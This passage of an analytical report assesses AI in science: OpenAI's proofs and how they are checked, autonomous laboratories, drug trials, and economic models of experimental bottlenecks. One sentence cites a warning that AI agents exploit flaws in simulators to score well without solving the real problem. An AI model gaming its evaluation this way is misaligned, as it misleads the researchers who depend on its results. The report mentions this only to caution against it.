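Lean had already checked the steps, so the committee of physicists worked on this kind of ambiguity, checking that the definitions and the theorem matched standard usage. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said on 10 November that they were satisfied, but did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) later disclosed in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem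 had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the work it built on.

Much of that work came from Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the underlying techniques in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. Witten calls the result a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. A proof of the mass gap might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. Witten guesses that such a proof is far off, because the AI would have no comparable groundwork to build on.

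In computer science, a correct theorem can still be useless in practice. On the same day, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which *n* switches must be set on or off to satisfy a list of simple conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods are faster, but if the hypothesis is true, every method's running time grows exponentially, at no less than some fixed rate. If it's false, then for any such rate, some method beats it. For 1,000 switches, going from 2^(n/10) steps to 2^(n/100) would reduce the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about a thousand.

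But the theorem allows each method a fixed overhead, which could be so large that nobody could ever run it. To schedule flights faster, someone still has to find a method that works on real problems and run it. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, so a disproof would matter to theorists whether or not the methods are practical. OpenAI asked outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain the result.

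### The load on human readers

If an expert needed one working week to check each manuscript, which is quick for research mathematics, checking all 722 would take one person about 15 years. The work is also hard to divide, because only a handful of people may know a given topic well enough. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

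Formal proofs could remove much of this work. Assuming one main result for each of the 372 families, about 215 main results still lacked a formal proof, and OpenAI says it will add more proofs. Somebody still has to check that each formal theorem states the intended result. For Yang–Mills, that took five eminent physicists about two weeks after the announcement. The physicists had planned to assess the rest of OpenAI's physics results before releasing them, but dropped that plan after criticism. On 25 November they published everything they had and marked the remaining items as unassessed.

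Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Mathematicians would have more material to go through, but they would also learn which kinds of problem are still hard for the model, which they can't learn from a list of successes. Others object to checking the companies' results for them at all, and one group, the Association for Human Mathematics, has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

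Human reading speed may not limit the number of theorems for long, because an AI system can use a formal theorem in its next proof even if nobody understands why the theorem is true. But the speed of reading and rewriting matters a great deal if people want to learn new methods from the results. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that people have struggled to do this with Navier–Stokes. That speed also matters as long as people choose what to study next.

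### General skill or a good verifier?

OpenAI apparently didn't build a special system for mathematics. It describes the Navier–Stokes model as a new internal model that did unusually well on its benchmarks, "including mathematics". This fits the company's earlier approach. In July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported on a model that reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that OpenAI called a general-purpose reasoning model. The same reinforcement-learning system had also helped to train ChatGPT Agent and a strong coding model, so OpenAI's work on mathematics and software already shared a training method.

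But a general model may still have had an enormous amount of training on proofs. OpenAI hasn't said what it trained the model on, so the results fit two explanations.

According to the transfer explanation, the model has become better at reasoning, and mathematics is where this shows first. Its results range from number theory to mathematical physics, and most of them lack a formal proof, so it seems able to write sound arguments without having Lean check each one. It may also be choosing some of its own questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the model did choose them, and they turn out to be good questions, it has some of the judgement that the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues lacked.

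The verifier explanation is that the model is good at mathematics because developers can give it endless problems and score its attempts automatically. For a related reason, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect faster progress in fields where computers can check results. The two most famous results, on Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, also fit the verifier explanation fairly well. In both cases, people had already supplied a precise question and a promising strategy, and the remaining work was very long and difficult but had a clear endpoint.

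The transfer experiments on smaller models gave mixed results, so they don't settle the question. Models have improved at mathematics and AI research together, but that doesn't settle it either, because the same training may have improved both.

Sealed data from physics could help separate the explanations. Physicists often hide the final result of an experiment from themselves until they have fixed their analysis, so that their hopes can't influence the analysis. Before the physicists look at the result, evaluators could ask several generations of a company's models to explain an existing puzzle and commit to a numerical prediction. No program could score the explanation while the model was working on it. If the models that improved most at mathematics also made much better predictions, that would support transfer. If their predictions didn't improve while their proofs did, the verifier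 explanation would look much stronger. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI plans to keep testing its most advanced models on other scientific problems as well as mathematics. We will learn more from those tests if some of the problems have answers that nobody yet knows and that no program can check while the model is working.

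## The evidence from laboratories and clinics

Biologists usually have to test promising ideas on living cells, unlike mathematicians, who can check a proof at a desk. Self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry out most of them, offer some of the best evidence on whether AI systems can do science that requires physical experiments.

Automated research is older than language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review, traces it to a "robot scientist" called Adam, which generated hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them with its own equipment. Adam's makers described its design in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009, and manual experiments later confirmed its conclusions. A successor, Eve, searched for drugs, using statistics to pick promising compounds instead of testing them all. It found that an anticancer compound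 might also work against malaria.

Both robots could investigate only the kinds of question their makers had prepared them for. Newer laboratories add language models, which can read papers, plan an experiment and write the code that runs the machines. A general model doesn't need rebuilding for each science, so these laboratories are a better test of direct transfer than Adam was.

### Running the instruments

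AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that carries out experiments on DNA from requests in ordinary language. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how six AI agents share the work. One plans the procedure, with help from a second that searches the literature and a third that checks which chemicals are in stock. A fourth suggests improvements when results are poor. The last two write the code for the instruments and run it.

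The team's most ambitious test was to store a 46-byte quotation in DNA and read it back. The agents converted the text into the four letters of DNA, used the machines to build and read 78 short strands, and decoded the result. In the 2025 preprint, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, or about three and a half hours per character. In the version that *Nature* published on 4 November 2026, it took about 200 hours. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, reports 11,382 machine operations on more than 20 kinds of equipment. People chose the task, restocked supplies and maintained the machines. The message came back without errors, which is a convincing check because a serious mistake at almost any stage would have garbled it.

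AutoDNA also improved the procedure for making DNA. The machines add one letter at a time, so small losses at each step accumulate. The agents' first procedure succeeded at 93% of steps, which would leave only 56% of eight-letter strands complete. Over several rounds, they changed a washing solution and some concentrations and raised the success rate to about 98%, which would leave more than 80% complete. They then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield dropped. Wu and colleagues describe the result as comparable to the best published by human scientists. The agents had access to that literature, which may have helped them choose what to change.

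The preprint claims that AutoDNA triples throughput. In the main example, good scheduling cut the time from 1,435 minutes to 399, but the comparison was with the same machines doing one job at a time, and any competent laboratory manager would also run jobs side by side. In another test, AutoDNA found a cancer-related mutation in a DNA sample. Clinical tests had already found the same mutation, according to Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu*, so the result is good evidence that the laboratory works but isn't a discovery.

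The most useful part of AutoDNA for other sciences may be how its agents control instruments. Laboratory machines come from many manufacturers and take different commands. An agent reads each machine's manual and turns the machine's functions into small pieces of code with plain-language descriptions. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, it writes one function to set the temperature and another to start the run. When the team withheld these descriptions, the agent that writes code could produce only a vague outline. With them, it wrote code that ran, included a step to close the tubes before heating them, and added a missing step without which the machines would have measured empty wells. When another experiment was using the heater, the agent switched to a thermal cycler that could hold the same temperature.

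If every laboratory has to describe its machines separately, a system that runs one laboratory can't simply move to the next. SiLA 2, an open standard for laboratory equipment, addresses part of this problem by giving software a common way to identify what instruments can do. Laboratories still need a way to turn a scientist's written procedure into commands. Jiang (2026) describes ProtoPilot, a system that does this, and a test of it on 294 tasks from 98 expert procedures. The test includes checks on the devices and real experiments, because a procedure that reads well is still useless if a quantity is wrong or a machine can't handle the volume.

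Robots are much worse at handling things that nobody has arranged for them. In *AutoBio*, Lan (2026) tested leading robot-control models in a simulated biology laboratory and found large gaps in precise handling, visual reasoning and following instructions. Self-driving laboratories mostly avoid the problem by using purpose-built machines and putting everything in a known place. That works well for experiments people repeat thousands of times, but less well for a new one that needs unusual glassware.

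### Generating hypotheses and testing them

AutoDNA mostly did things people already knew how to do. A group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, led by Ross King, who built Adam and Eve, set out to find something new about yeast. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's system generated 1,933 hypotheses.

The hypotheses came mostly from methods older than language models. The team assembled about 60,000 facts about yeast, such as which chemicals harm a strain that lacks a particular gene. A logic program searched the facts for patterns, and a statistical model linked those patterns to the levels of amino acids in the cells. For example, strains that cope badly with lithium tend to contain less arginine, which suggests that extra arginine should help yeast withstand lithium. Language models then designed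 an experiment for each chosen hypothesis and put it in a form that the laboratory's software could use.

In the experiment, extra arginine made little difference. Low arginine may accompany sensitivity to lithium without causing it, and further thinking about the same facts might never have revealed that.

The paper gives results for nine hypotheses. Eight were among the original 1,933, and the system derived the ninth from the results of an earlier experiment. It settled one of the nine from data it already had, so it ran new experiments for the other eight. In three cases, resistance changed in the predicted direction, and a control experiment with a different amino acid suggested that the effect was specific:

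- Arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast.
- Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, a compound that cells also make themselves.
- Aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid.

Only the caffeine result fully matched its hypothesis, including the prediction that the yeast would take up the added substance. Glutamate levels inside the cells didn't clearly rise, and aminoadipate levels fell, so the other two effects probably work in some other way. Even so, the group reports the arginine and aminoadipate effects as new. Using one result to choose the next experiment is also closer to ordinary science than improving a known recipe is.

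People set the limits of the search, prepared chemicals, occasionally moved samples between machines, and checked proposed experiments for safety. The software chose the individual hypotheses, taking the most strongly weighted one for each amino acid it studied. But the language models struggled with hypotheses involving several conditions, and sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. Brunnsåker and colleagues didn't test how many useful hypotheses a human yeast biologist would have produced from the same 60,000 facts, so we can't tell whether three out of nine is good. Their paper has passed peer review, but that doesn't usually involve repeating the experiments, as was done to confirm Adam's discoveries.

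King and a co-author expect such systems to supplement scientists for now rather than replace them, according to a university announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). King thinks people are still essential for setting priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics.

### Competing with a human benchmark

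Biologists can make proteins without living cells by mixing the contents of broken-open bacteria with DNA and various chemicals. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks asked GPT-5 to find a cheaper mixture than humans had found for making a fluorescent protein, whose glow makes it easy to measure. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that an autonomous laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures over six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

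GPT-5 contributed some good ideas. Before it had seen the rival group's paper, it suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in that group's method. It also made few serious mistakes. Only two of the 480 trays of experiments it designed had fundamental flaws, partly because software rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out. (One of the two was caused by a wrong unit conversion, which left every well containing nothing but two sugars.)

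But people did a lot of the work. They chose the problem, wrote the code that ran the machines, prepared and loaded the materials, and changed the stock solutions when early results varied too much between repeats. Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the largest improvement came when several things changed at once. GPT-5 had just received internet access, data-analysis tools and a copy of the rival's paper, while Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, so nobody can say how much of the gain was due to GPT-5.

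The published costs also suggest that "GPT-5 cut the cost by 40%" gives the model too much credit. The rival's mixture costs $1,676 a litre, and the winning mixture about $1,280. Less than a fifth of that saving came from the chemicals GPT-5 was choosing. The rest came from using less bacterial extract and less DNA, and the standard protocol fixed both amounts. GPT-5 still had to find chemicals that worked well with those smaller amounts, and the winning mixture did produce more protein.

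The comparison is also with another laboratory's published figure, not the result of a side-by-side test. The mixture worked less reliably for other proteins. The team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve, and six appeared in large enough amounts to see in a standard test. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) covered it in June. Michael Jewett, the Stanford bioengineer whose laboratory set the earlier benchmark, nevertheless called the work "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

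In a minor finding about scientific judgement, Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that scoring designs before testing them had helped. In the first three rounds, a second language model played a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs, and the team used the scores to decide which to run. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling after the team stopped using the scores. A laboratory needs to be very good at telling which ideas are promising if it can afford only ten tests, but not if it can run tens of thousands of cheap ones.

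### Deciding whether a result is new

The best-known automated materials laboratory is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with X-rays. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that it had made over 40 new materials with little human help. Other chemists doubted that the materials were new and that the data supported the claims. According to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*, their critique, posted in January 2024, found "systematic errors all the way through", in both the calculations and the experiments. *Nature* later published a correction.

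The dispute shows a weakness in any laboratory that feeds its results straight into its next experiment. If the software mistakes a known material for a new one, the laboratory records a success and continues, so working faster produces more mistakes. The robots had made real powders. The dispute was about how to interpret the scans, which is thinking rather than physical work.

The A-Lab has since become faster and more capable. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, puts its pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes further experiments, while people set the direction of research, decide what to test next and fix the robots. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets a message, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

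Even when a finding is sound, people may disagree about who made it. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times reported the group's account under the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

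Both accounts could be true. Suppose a biologist gives a model four years of unpublished results, and the model proposes an explanation that nobody had thought of. That is useful, but it may have depended mostly on the biologist's choice of what to study and what to include. If the biologist had already guessed the answer and hinted at it in the question, the model deserves much less credit. As with OpenAI's mathematics, outsiders would need the full record of what people told the model to judge how much it contributed. A fair test of direct transfer would be to give the same information to the model and to a human expert who hadn't worked on the problem, then compare their answers.

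### Whether a chatbot can teach laboratory skills

Since robots are still clumsy, AI systems might get more laboratory work done by guiding people. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They were mainly concerned that chatbots might help untrained people misuse biology. Both groups attempted standard laboratory tasks, one with the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other with only the internet.

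In the AI group, 5.2% of people (about four) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the other group. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues got a little more information by pooling results from the individual tasks. They estimate that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

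The trial shows that access to a model that knows a lot about biology was not enough to make most novices competent in the laboratory. Much of the skill is manual, and much of it is noticing when something looks wrong. A beginner who doesn't notice a problem can't ask the model about it. This is a reason not to treat a model's high score on a biology exam as evidence that it can get experiments done.

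We can't infer from the trial how well the models of 2026 would do. They are much better at reasoning, and a model that could watch through a camera might spot mistakes that a novice wouldn't think to mention. The trial is also weak evidence about experienced technicians, who already have the practical skill and might only need a good plan. To test that, researchers could ask skilled technicians to carry out plans from current models and from expert biologists, without telling them which was which.

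### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Drug companies have used AI to find or design compounds for about a decade, and some of those compounds have now been through trials. A phase I trial mainly tests whether a drug is safe, usually in a small number of volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that it works in patients, and phase III tests this in much larger groups. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) counted 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered human trials by the end of 2023.

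| Phase | Completed | Successful | Success rate | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 24 | 21 | 88% | 40–65% |
| II | 10 | 4 | 40% | About the same |

The phase I result looks like a real improvement. Even allowing for chance, the true success rate is probably above 65%. The phase II numbers are so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some of the molecules were also existing drugs that software had matched to a new disease, and these are more likely to be safe.

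If software does help drugs more in phase I than in phase II, the difference makes sense. Chemists have a lot of data on what makes a compound toxic or hard to absorb, so software can learn to avoid those problems, which helps in phase I. Phase II tests whether acting on a particular protein treats the disease. Drugs often fail there because the original idea about the disease was wrong, and designing a better molecule doesn't correct that error.

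Two drugs have gone further since that count. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, treats a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped to choose both the protein it acts on and the compound itself. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) reports a phase II trial in 71 patients. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial was mainly a test of safety. In December 2025, Takeda announced that its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, had succeeded in two phase III trials. The pill's designers used software that combines machine learning with physics simulations, so people disagree about whether to call it AI-designed.

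The stages before human trials have become shorter. Insilico says it usually gets from the start of a project to a compound ready for final safety tests in 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. Human trials haven't shortened in the same way. People first took rentosertib around the start of 2022, but the results of a trial that treated each patient for only twelve weeks didn't appear until 2025.

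### Sparse, delayed and noisy feedback

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, an August 2026 review by Marinka Zitnik and colleagues at Harvard, explains why biology is harder for AI systems than mathematics. It describes research as a loop in which a hypothesis leads to an experiment and the result leads to a better hypothesis. In mathematics, a model can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and keep the best, because checking them takes almost no time or money. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer, so AI systems have to learn from feedback that is "sparse, delayed, and noisy".

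Sparse feedback means that most ideas are never tested. The Chalmers system produced 1,933 hypotheses and tested a handful, so generating ten times as many would have added very little. A better way to choose among them would have been much more valuable, but a system learns to choose well by seeing how its choices turn out in tests.

Long delays between decisions and results make it hard to tell which decision caused a failure. If a drug fails in phase II, the cause may be the choice of target protein, the dose, the patients or the measure of success, and a team may have made those decisions years apart. Reinforcement learning would have to correct all of these decisions from a single low score.

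The OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment shows how many extra repeats noise can require. At first, repeats of the same mixture could differ by more than 40% of their average. After staff improved the solutions, this fell to about 17% in a typical tray. Averaging *n* repeats reduces random error by a factor of √*n*, so without the improvement the laboratory would have needed (40/17)² times as many repeats, or between five and six times as many, to get the same precision. The staff's work therefore improved precision more than having five times as many robots would have.

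Smith and colleagues are more optimistic. Their experiment collected almost 150,000 measurements in six months, and they think laboratories like Ginkgo's can already produce enough data for reinforcement learning. They are probably right for some problems. Each reaction in their experiment took about a day, which is quick for biology, and the glow of the protein gave a single number to improve. But a model trained on those measurements would mainly learn how to mix ingredients for making proteins. It's much less clear that it would learn to choose a good target for a heart drug.

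For the slower questions, Zitnik proposes getting more out of each result. AI would keep a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it, and review old hypotheses as new data arrived. Scientists would decide which experiments to run. The Chalmers database already does a simple version of this. When the system proposed that the amino acid proline makes yeast more sensitive to formic acid, it found that an earlier experiment had used the same combination as a control. Those data showed no such effect, so nobody had to run a new experiment.

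### Who does what

Language models can now take on much of the reading, coding and routine analysis in an experiment. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, argue that humans remain responsible for deciding what to delegate and how to review it. The table shows how the work is divided between humans and models at each stage.

| Stage | Automated in some laboratories | Assisted by AI | Still done by people |
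|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Ranking hypotheses of a fixed kind, as at Chalmers | Suggesting ideas | Setting the goal and the limits of the search |
| Reading the literature | Finding published procedures, as in AutoDNA | Summarising and comparing papers | Deciding which findings to trust |
| Designing the experiment | Choosing mixtures and conditions within set limits | Suggesting new ingredients | Setting those limits and reviewing safety |
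| Programming the instruments | Writing and correcting code, as in AutoDNA | Turning written procedures into commands | Writing the machine protocols, as at Ginkgo |
| Preparing materials | Tracking what is in stock | Pointing out unreliable results | Preparing solutions, restocking and loading |
| Running the experiment | Mixing, heating and measuring on prepared machines | Guiding a person through the steps | Delicate or unusual handling, and moving samples between unconnected machines |
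| Dealing with faults | Switching to another instrument when one is busy | Alerting staff, as at the A-Lab | Repairs and maintenance |
| Analysing results | Routine measurements and statistics | Proposing explanations | Judging surprising results |
| Confirming a discovery | Checks with a known answer, such as recovering a stored message | Searching for earlier work | Judging novelty and repeating the work independently |
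| Testing in patients | Little | Choosing compounds and planning trials | Recruiting, treating and monitoring patients, and approving the drug |

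## How much slow experiments limit the gain

Suppose that AI systems took over all the thinking in biology and did it a hundred times faster than biologists do. Premise 3 holds for biology if discovery then speeds up a great deal, and fails if everyone ends up waiting for the same cells to grow. The simplest way to estimate the gain comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part was taking. Amdahl's law applies to research too. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

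1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 60 for thinking and 40 for experiments. If thinking became 100 times faster, it would take 0.6 weeks and the whole project would take 40.6 weeks, making it about 2.5 times faster. Instant thinking would save only another 0.6 weeks. If thinking had taken 90 of the 100 weeks, the same speedup would cut the project to 10.9 weeks, making it about 9 times faster.

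Amdahl's law assumes that scientists still run the same experiments, which people dispute. Someone with almost unlimited time to think might find that half the experiments were unnecessary.

### Trading thinking for experiments

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Here, it is the percentage by which a laboratory that wants the most discovery for its money would raise its ratio of thinking to experiments if thinking became 1% cheaper relative to experiments. If the elasticity is 0, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments, just as extra left shoes are useless without extra right shoes.

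The usual formula keeps the elasticity constant however much of each input there is:

*Y* = [*a*Eʳ + (1 − *a*)Tʳ]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

*Y* is the pace of discovery, E is the amount of experiments and T is the amount of thinking, each as a multiple of today's level. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter relative to thinking. When the elasticity is 1, and r is therefore zero, the formula becomes *Y* = Eᵃ × T^(1 − *a*).

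With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, r is about −0.43. If thinking rises 100-fold and experiments stay at 1, Tʳ is 0.139. The average of 1 and 0.139 is 0.569, and raising that to the power 1/r gives 3.7, so discovery goes 3.7 times faster. Adding more thinking shrinks Tʳ towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 0.5 to the power 1/r, or about 5. At an elasticity of 1, the same 100-fold rise in thinking makes discovery ten times faster, and there is no limit to the speedup from adding more.

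| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |

For a tenfold increase in thinking, the choice of elasticity makes fairly little difference. For a 10,000-fold increase, it makes nearly all the difference. (Amdahl's law is the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5, when each weight equals that activity's share of the time.)

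The weights matter as much as the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.7, lowering the weight on experiments from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 5 to about 43, while raising the weight to 0.8 lowers the ceiling to about 1.7. A single ceiling for all of science therefore makes little sense. A theoretical chemist and someone who studies ageing in mice could have the same elasticity but very different ceilings.

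### Why people use 0.7

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for research, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge in their article for Epoch AI. They were writing about AI research, where experiments need computing power, and they borrowed a figure from US manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated that the elasticity between labour and capital there had been about 0.7 since 1970. Erdil and Barnett reason that inputs in other parts of the economy often complement each other, so we should expect something similar in research until someone measures it. The version published in *Econometrica* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) puts the figure between 0.5 and 0.7, and at 0.5 the ceiling is only 2.

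In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons why a factory may be a poor guide. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply the amount of thinking in a field by thousands. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs, whereas AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

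Forethought also finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. With slightly rounded numbers, it gets a ceiling of a sixfold speedup in AI software progress, and it doubts that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would achieve no more than that. It thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, an informed guess based partly on conversations with AI researchers. That guess is weak evidence about biology. Extrapolating from small changes could also make the estimated elasticity too high, and the true elasticity in a slow laboratory science could be well below 0.7.

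Erdil and Barnett also point out that scientists have already automated a lot of programming and laboratory work without causing explosive progress. This is consistent with strong bottlenecks, but it's weak evidence for them. If software libraries and better instruments replaced a tenth of the work in a project, Amdahl's law would predict a speed-up of only about 11%, even if the rest could easily be automated later.

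The calculations above also keep the number of experiments fixed, but a real laboratory could use the money it saved on thinking to run more experiments. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on whatever mix of people and machines gives the fastest progress. If half the budget went to thinking and AI makes thinking almost free, the laboratory can afford twice as many experiments. With an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling then rises from about 5 to about 10. That only works if the laboratory can buy what it lacks. A laboratory that needs old mice, for example, can buy more mice but can't make them age faster.

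### Six ways around slow experiments

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes an allowance for experiments slowing progress. A simple model that ignores experiments implies that a 1,000-fold increase in research effort over ten years would produce more than a century of technological progress in that time. To be conservative, Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. But if the elasticity is 0.7 and the quantity of experiments stays fixed, 1,000 times as much thinking makes discovery 4.5 times as fast, and 10,000 times as much makes it only 4.8 times as fast. The tenfold allowance is therefore enough only if scientists can also get more experiments, or need fewer. Forethought thinks this is possible, and both it and others suggest several ways to do it.

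The most direct way to need fewer experiments is to choose them better. Forethought argues that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research labour on designing the most useful ones. This could help a lot in genetics, where testing cleverly chosen groups of genes can replace hundreds of separate tests. It helps less in particle physics, because if two theories differ only at energies that no existing accelerator can reach, no experiment physicists can run today will distinguish them.

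Laboratories can also run more experiments at once. The laboratory in the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment could test thousands of protein mixtures side by side. Crop breeding is harder to speed up this way. A breeder who wants one plant's drought resistance and another's yield has to cross them, grow the offspring, pick the best and cross those. Extra fields would give her more plants to choose from in each generation, but she would still need the same number of generations.

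Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks economic models have neglected this limit. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No matter how many engineers there are, they can't do this in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, could shorten the process, but developing those tools takes time too. Large teams may also duplicate work. Copies of a single model tend to share biases, and Trammell suspects a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

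Simulation replaces experiments altogether when scientists know the relevant laws and can compute their consequences. Physicists simulate colliding black holes to predict what the resulting gravitational waves should look like, which helps them recognise a real signal in a noisy detector. But nobody can simulate a whole cell, and models trained to predict the effects of gene changes have struggled to beat simple averages. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem.

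One recommendation is to use simulators to filter candidates before laboratory testing, which can be very valuable even when the simulator is mediocre. Suppose one candidate drug in 100 works, and a simulator rejects 90% of the duds while keeping 90% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes 90 good ones and 990 duds, raising the laboratory's success rate from 1% to about 8%. But laboratories still have to run the remaining experiments, and each one takes as long as before.

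Old data can make new experiments unnecessary if the data already contain the answer. This worked for protein structure, where AlphaFold learned from half a century of measurements, but it often fails for medical treatments. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a certain drug lived longer. Perhaps the drug helped them, or perhaps doctors gave it only to patients strong enough to tolerate it. If nobody recorded how strong the patients were, even a cleverer analyst may be unable to tell which explanation is right. Tomašev and colleagues therefore see old records mainly as a way to narrow down hypotheses before anyone pays for a trial.

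Equipment can become cheap enough to end a shortage of experiments. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and a single laboratory can now answer questions that once took an international project. But the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation, even as chemists got much better machines for designing and screening compounds. According to Tomašev and colleagues, much of the expense comes from clinical trials, which need patients, administrators and people to monitor them. New drugs also have to improve on a growing number of existing ones.

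Robots could speed up some experiments. They already work well in materials chemistry, where the A-Lab's machines mix and bake powders through the night. Forethought likens the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to an extremely drunk person, but notes that a surgical robot steered by a human can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside. This suggests that the hardware is often good enough but needs better control, which AI researchers could work on. However, robots only replace manual work, and much of the delay in slow sciences has other causes. In ecology, for example, even a perfect robot would have to wait until spring to count nests.

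Since these methods can be combined, modest improvements in experiments could matter more than enormous improvements in thinking. In the 100-week project, suppose that better choices halve the 40 weeks of experiments and better equipment halves what is left. The project then takes 10.6 weeks, so it is more than nine times faster than the original rather than 2.5 times. Making the thinking another thousand times faster instead would save less than a week. It would make sense for an AI system used to speed up biology to spend much of its time inventing laboratory methods.

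### Amodei's estimate for biology

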